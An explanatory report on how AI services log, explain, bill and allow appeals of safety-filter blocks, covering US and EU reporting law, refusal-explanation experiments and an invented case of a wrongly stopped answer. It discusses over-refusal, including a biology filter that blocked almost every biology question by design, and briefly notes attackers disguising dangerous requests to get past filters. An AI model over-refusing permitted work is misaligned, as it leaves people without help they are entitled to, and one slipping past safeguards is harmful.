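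A district judge sided with California in December 2023, treating the reports as factual disclosures by a business, which a state can require fairly freely. The federal appeals court for the western states reversed him in September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. People disagree about whether a post is hate speech or only harsh criticism, and the court reasoned that a company can't fill in the report without taking a position on that question in words the state chose. It suggested that California could have asked for less, such as a sample of removed posts without the grounds for removal. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the category reporting requirement, though companies still have to publish their terms.

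New York passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in December 2024. X sued again in June 2025, arguing that New York had copied the provisions that failed in California. The Ninth Circuit had already rejected the usual defense of such laws, that they only require disclosure and leave every moderation decision to the company, but its rulings don't bind courts in New York.

Neither case concerns AI output, and a court might see a filter on a company's own model differently from a decision about somebody's post. If the California reasoning does apply to AI output, it would affect some reason codes much more than others. A compulsory count of blocked "disinformation" would face the same objection, but a count of masked phone numbers would not, since nobody disputes what a phone number is. Counts of crisis referrals also seem fairly safe, because the operator only reports how often it showed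 a notice that the law already requires.

A legislature could also let companies report under their own codes and publish the definitions. That avoids making companies use the state's wording, but the regulator then has to compare one company's "general harms" with another's "dangerous content". Supporters of common categories are right that this is a problem, and the ruling leaves them without a good way to solve it. Companies could still voluntarily adopt a shared list or map their codes to one.

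### From log fields to legal reports

To support these reports, the log must also include the user's country, when staff first learned of an incident, and the mark for crisis referrals. The country matters because a DSA report covers only users in the EU. The table shows what each report requires, which fields could supply it, and what a company would have to find elsewhere.

| Report | What it needs | Fields that supply it | What the log can't supply |
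|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs for high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Automatic record of events, kept for at least six months | Time, model version, detectors that ran, action code | Whether the system is high-risk |
| AI Act incident report, Article 73 | The incident, its likely cause and the corrective action | Time staff learned of it, model version, action code, later outcome | Proof that the system caused the harm |
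| EU code of practice incident report | Chain of events, outputs, failed safeguards, near misses | Conversation ID, stored text, detector, score, threshold, reviewed near misses | Who suffered harm outside the service |
| Incident reports in California, New York and Illinois | Date, why the incident qualifies, plain description, internal use | Time, time staff learned of it, model version | Deaths and damage; theft of weights; whether a model meant to deceive |
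| Illinois audit (from 2028) | Evidence that the developer followed its safety framework | Rule, detector, version, threshold, detectors that ran | Tests before release, security of the weights, staff responsibilities |
| DSA statement of reasons | Restriction, facts, ground, and the clause or law | Action code, ground, rule and harm, for users' content only | Anything about a blocked answer, which the duty doesn't cover |
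| Harmonised DSA report | Actions by category, detection method and restriction; accuracy of automated tools | Country, action code, harm mapped to the EU's categories, detector | Users' notices; error rates, unless reviewers have coded a sample |
| SB 243 report (from July 2027) | Crisis referral notices in a calendar year | Crisis referral mark, time | Referrals in the model's own words, unless the service detects them |

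## What users, auditors and the public should each see

The network administrator would see none of these legal reports, and still doesn't know that a filter blocked one model's answer and a weaker model wrote the one on the screen. The administrator needs a plain reason and a way to object. An auditor needs the rule, the evidence and the detector's result. The public needs counts that can't be used to identify anyone.

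It is safer for a company to keep one record of each decision and show each reader some of its fields under the same reference number, so that an auditor can check what the user saw. If the company wrote a separate account for each reader, the accounts might disagree. For example, a user could be told that a request was dangerous while the auditor's file lists a commercial term as the reason.

| Field | The user concerned | An auditor | The public |
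|---|---|---|---|
| Action and outcome | In a sentence | Codes for both | Counts by code |
| Harm | Plain label | Primary and additional harms, with the provider's original code | Counts, with small ones withheld |
| Rule | Clause, with a link | Clause and version | Text of the policy, with dated changes |
| Stage | Whether a message, a file or the answer set off the filter | Yes | Counts |
| Detector and version | Only that software made the decision | Yes | Dates of major updates |
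| Score and threshold | No | Yes | Error rates instead |
| Text | The user's own prompt | A sample, under access controls | None |
| Time and IDs | Time and a reference number | Yes, with pseudonyms | Quarter or year only |
| Charge | Yes | Yes | The pricing rule |
| Appeal | How to appeal, the deadline and the result | Outcome code and who decided | Appeals and results by harm |

Leaving out names doesn't make the public counts anonymous. If a company reports one child exploitation case in a small country in the week of a publicised arrest, readers may connect the two. The company could withhold counts below ten, but if the total is 5,000 and the published categories add up to 4,997, anyone can work out that the missing category had three cases. The company then has to withhold a second category or publish less often.

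The public also needs dated notes on what changed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and the January edition listed 1.45 million for the previous six months. Readers can't tell from the totals alone whether abuse rose nearly eightfold or Anthropic got better at finding it.

### How much detail to give a user

A specific reason lets users fix harmless requests that were blocked. Because Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, the cause may be an attached file or a web page. A user who doesn't know this could reword a message repeatedly without success. Anthropic also warns that a flagged request can set off the filter again if it is still part of the conversation, and says that editing the earlier message often helps.

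The reason shown to a user has to fit the case. Li and colleagues use the label "statement of principle" for refusals that cite a broad moral principle without linking it to the request. Such a statement would suit almost any refusal, so it gives the user nothing to correct or dispute.

The objection to detailed reason codes is that they also help people get past the filter. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers already disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research. Telling them exactly what the filter blocks would presumably make that easier.

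Showing users a score or a flagged passage is much riskier than showing them a category, because it reveals how the filter works. A category reveals little, since users already know what they asked for and the policy is public. A reasonable default is therefore to tell users which rule the service applied and what kind of content triggered it, and to keep the detector's result for the auditor. The drawback is that users can't argue against evidence they haven't seen, and they depend on the auditor to look at it.

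Anthropic's practice is close to this default. Its API returns a category and a sentence saying, for example, that a request "could enable cyber harm". The sentence contains no score or threshold. Anthropic's public account of its biology filter is equally general, though it discloses a safety margin in which the filter blocks requests that are very likely harmless.

The amount of help varies by category, though. For "reasoning_extraction", Anthropic lists common causes, such as a form with a field for the model's reasoning, and points developers to an approved way of getting a summary. If a reworded request still fails, they can contact support with the request ID. The guide gives only a short definition for "bio". This difference makes sense because a "reasoning_extraction" problem often has a harmless fix that Anthropic is willing to explain.

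Amazon gives some developers far more detail. One of its tools returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category and the position of any personal data it finds, according to a walk-through by the cloud company Classmethod. These developers need the scores to tune the filter they run, but their users don't have to see them.

Companies can also help specialists without explaining blocks in more detail. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser safeguards on its Opus models, and has a similar programme for life scientists. Vetted users run into fewer blocks. Students and hobbyists who can't pass the vetting still see only the general notice.

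None of this justifies hiding the intervention itself, as Anthropic first did with its limits on AI research, because people can't contest a decision they don't know about.

### Plain words and support codes

Suppose someone asks one of Google's image models for a party invitation and includes a home address. The filter may return support code 92201652, which Google's table defines as personal information in the prompt, such as a card number or home address. A user who sees only the number has to know that the table exists and find it. If the message gave the reason in plain words, the user could fix the request in seconds.

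Numeric codes stay the same when Google rewrites a description, work in every language, and let a customer quote one to a support team without repeating the offending text. But they don't protect against probing, because the table is public and a determined attacker will look the number up. People with no reason to expect a block are the most likely to stay confused.

Anthropic's pairing of a short code with a sentence is better. A service could add a number for support staff. It should also write the sentences in advance, one for each combination of code and rule, and log which version the user saw. Otherwise, a customer that logs only the category can't prove what its users read.

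### Charging for refusals

Users also find out about a block from their bill. Anthropic charges for refusals before any output to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies only to the three categories where Anthropic measures few false positives, which don't include "cyber".

If a filter stops an answer midway, the customer pays for the prompt and the words already written, whatever the category. Under these rules, the administrator's request would have been free if the filter had stopped it at once, but not after 120 words. The second model's answer costs extra, although Anthropic credits some of the cost of switching.

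Refusals in every category also count against the customer's rate limit (the cap on requests in a given period), whether or not they are billed. This limit may hinder repeated attempts more than the charge does, since a short prompt costs very little. Anthropic has published no evidence that charging for refusals reduces repeated attempts.

SpaceXAI's *Pricing*, the price list for developers who use Grok, sets a fee of $0.05 for each violation caught before generation in one of its APIs. Grok 4.7 normally costs $2 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the fee is 50 times the tenth of a cent it costs to read a 500-token question. This is a much stronger deterrent than Anthropic's charge, but also a much larger penalty for someone the filter stops by mistake.

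According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer pays only for the guardrail check if the prompt fails it, but also pays for the model if the answer fails. Microsoft warns that customers can't tell from an error code alone whether a request was free, and directs them to their usage records.

Charging for refusals by category gives customers a financial reason to dispute the code as well as the block. It also gives the provider a small reason to prefer the categories it bills for. Anthropic's help page doesn't describe a refund for a mistaken refusal. If a company charges for refusals, a successful appeal should cancel the charge.

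### Experiments on explanations

Two recent experiments tested how people react when a chatbot explains a refusal. Both build on a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the US each rate eight chatbot replies. Participants played a role with a harmless or malicious purpose and saw replies written in advance. The table gives the estimated average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

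| Reply | Frustration | Transparency | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.38 |
| Refusal without a reason | 5.15 | 2.72 | 1.70 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.61 | 4.25 | 2.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 4.57 | 3.58 | 2.59 |
| Vague partial answer | 3.41 | 4.41 | 3.96 |

Giving a reason made refusals seem much more transparent but only slightly less frustrating. The vague partial answer did best of the four alternatives to a full answer, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it. It is the worst of the four for accountability because it is designed to give no sign that anything was withheld, yet participants rated it at least as transparent as an honest refusal with a reason. A company that chose its replies by user ratings would therefore mislead its users and log many cases that are hard to code.

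In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of repeated refusals. They showed 599 people in the US a set of 18 questions, each with a correct answer, a false answer or no answer. Participants saw either zero, two or four refusals. Half of those who saw refusals also got a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough information or that its information conflicted.

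Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 5-point scale when participants saw two refusals. When they saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants who saw four refusals read each stock reason twice, so the reasons may have become less effective with repetition, or the participants may have lost patience. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

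These figures come from "cannot" refusals, so they may not apply to safety blocks. But they suggest that explanations won't make up for a filter that repeatedly interrupts the same people. A biologist whose questions trigger a broad filter every day needs a more accurate filter.

Both experiments measured how people felt. The main argument for giving a reason is that it helps people correct a harmless request or recognise a mistaken block. Neither experiment tested this, or whether reasons help attackers, so the case for giving reasons and the case for withholding detail both rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

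### Appeals and their outcomes

An Anthropic user who disagrees with a single block can press "Send feedback". Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its filters, but the user doesn't get a decision on their own case. Anthropic's formal appeal form is for banned accounts.

If a service offers appeals, it should add each result to the record of the original intervention as a new dated entry (the EU's public database has no field for appeal results). Otherwise, an auditor who counts hacking blocks will include those the company has already admitted were wrong. The entry should also show whether a person decided the appeal, because a filter that reviews its own decisions will mostly repeat them. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a parliamentary question to the Commission, cites the DSA's rule that platforms may not decide complaints by automated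 means alone, though that rule may not cover blocked AI answers.

"Won" and "lost" are too coarse as outcome codes. These six separate the results that affect error rates differently:

| Outcome code | What the reviewer found | Was the block a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The rule covers the content, and the reason code is right | No |
| Recoded | The rule covers the content, but the reason code is wrong | No |
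| Overturned | The rule doesn't cover the content | Yes |
| Safety margin | The content is harmless, but the company blocks such content on purpose | Report separately |
| Default | The reviewer couldn't see the content, so the user wins | Unknown |
| Closed | The user withdrew or missed the deadline | Unknown |

The safety-margin code is for cases like Anthropic's biology filter at launch, which blocked almost every biology question by design. Marking such cases "confirmed" hides the downside of that choice in the statistics, while marking them "overturned" counts management's decision as a filter error.

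Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms out of court. When a platform doesn't send the content, it decides for the user without judging the merits. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a large number of these default decisions. An AI service would have the same problem if it deleted the text before the deadline for appeals, so it should keep the text longer than the appeal period.

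Many appeals succeed. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged internally. Out-of-court bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds full or partial reversals in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39%. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of that total.

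These rates cover only people who appealed, so they don't show that platforms get a third or a half of their decisions wrong. Suppose a service blocks 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them by mistake, which is an error rate of 10%, and its reviewers always decide correctly. If 20% of the wrongly blocked users appeal and 1% of the others do, reviewers overturn 200 of 290 cases, or 69%. If wrongly blocked users tend to reword their requests instead, so that only 1% of them appeal, while 5% of the others do, reviewers overturn 10 of 460, or about 2%.

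Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but there was only about one appeal for every 30 bans. Many of those who didn't appeal may have been spammers who knew they would lose, and some may have been innocent people who gave up. To find out, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

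A company should publish the number of appeals and their outcomes next to the error rate from its own random sample. Many mistaken blocks and almost no appeals in a harm category suggest that users don't know they can object, though a large gap between the appeal figures and the error rate isn't in itself a fault.

### The network administrator's record

At 14:02:24 the service could have shown a notice like this: "A safety filter stopped the first answer because it might help someone break into a computer (usage policy, clause 4.2). Model B wrote this answer instead. You can ask for a review until 18 January 2027." The deadline falls two weeks before the service deletes the stopped text. The notice leaves out the score of 0.86 and the 120 words.

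In the invented case, the service does not send that notice until 12 November, after the break-in, when the administrator's employer asks what happened. The administrator then appeals all three interventions.

| Field | Row 1: stopped midway | Row 2: rerouted | Row 3: masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason shown | Possible help with hacking, clause 4.2 | Model B replaced Model A | The word PHONE |
| Shown at | 12 November | 12 November | 3 November, 14:02:24 |
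| Withheld from the user | Score, threshold, stopped text | Nothing | Score, threshold, phone number |
| Appeal received | 13 November | 13 November | 13 November |
| Decided by | A reviewer, 17 November | See row 1 | A reviewer, 17 November |
| Appeal outcome | Overturned | See row 1 | Default |
| Remedy | Stopped text released, charge refunded | See row 1 | None possible |

The reviewer finds that Model A's 120 words only repeated the manufacturer's public warning about the flaw, which clause 4.2 allows. The original code "hacking" stays in row 1, but the company no longer counts the block as justified. The user wins row 3 by default, because the service deleted the phone number and nobody can check whether it was public. The first notice came nine days after the request, so the administrator had no chance to appeal before the break-in.
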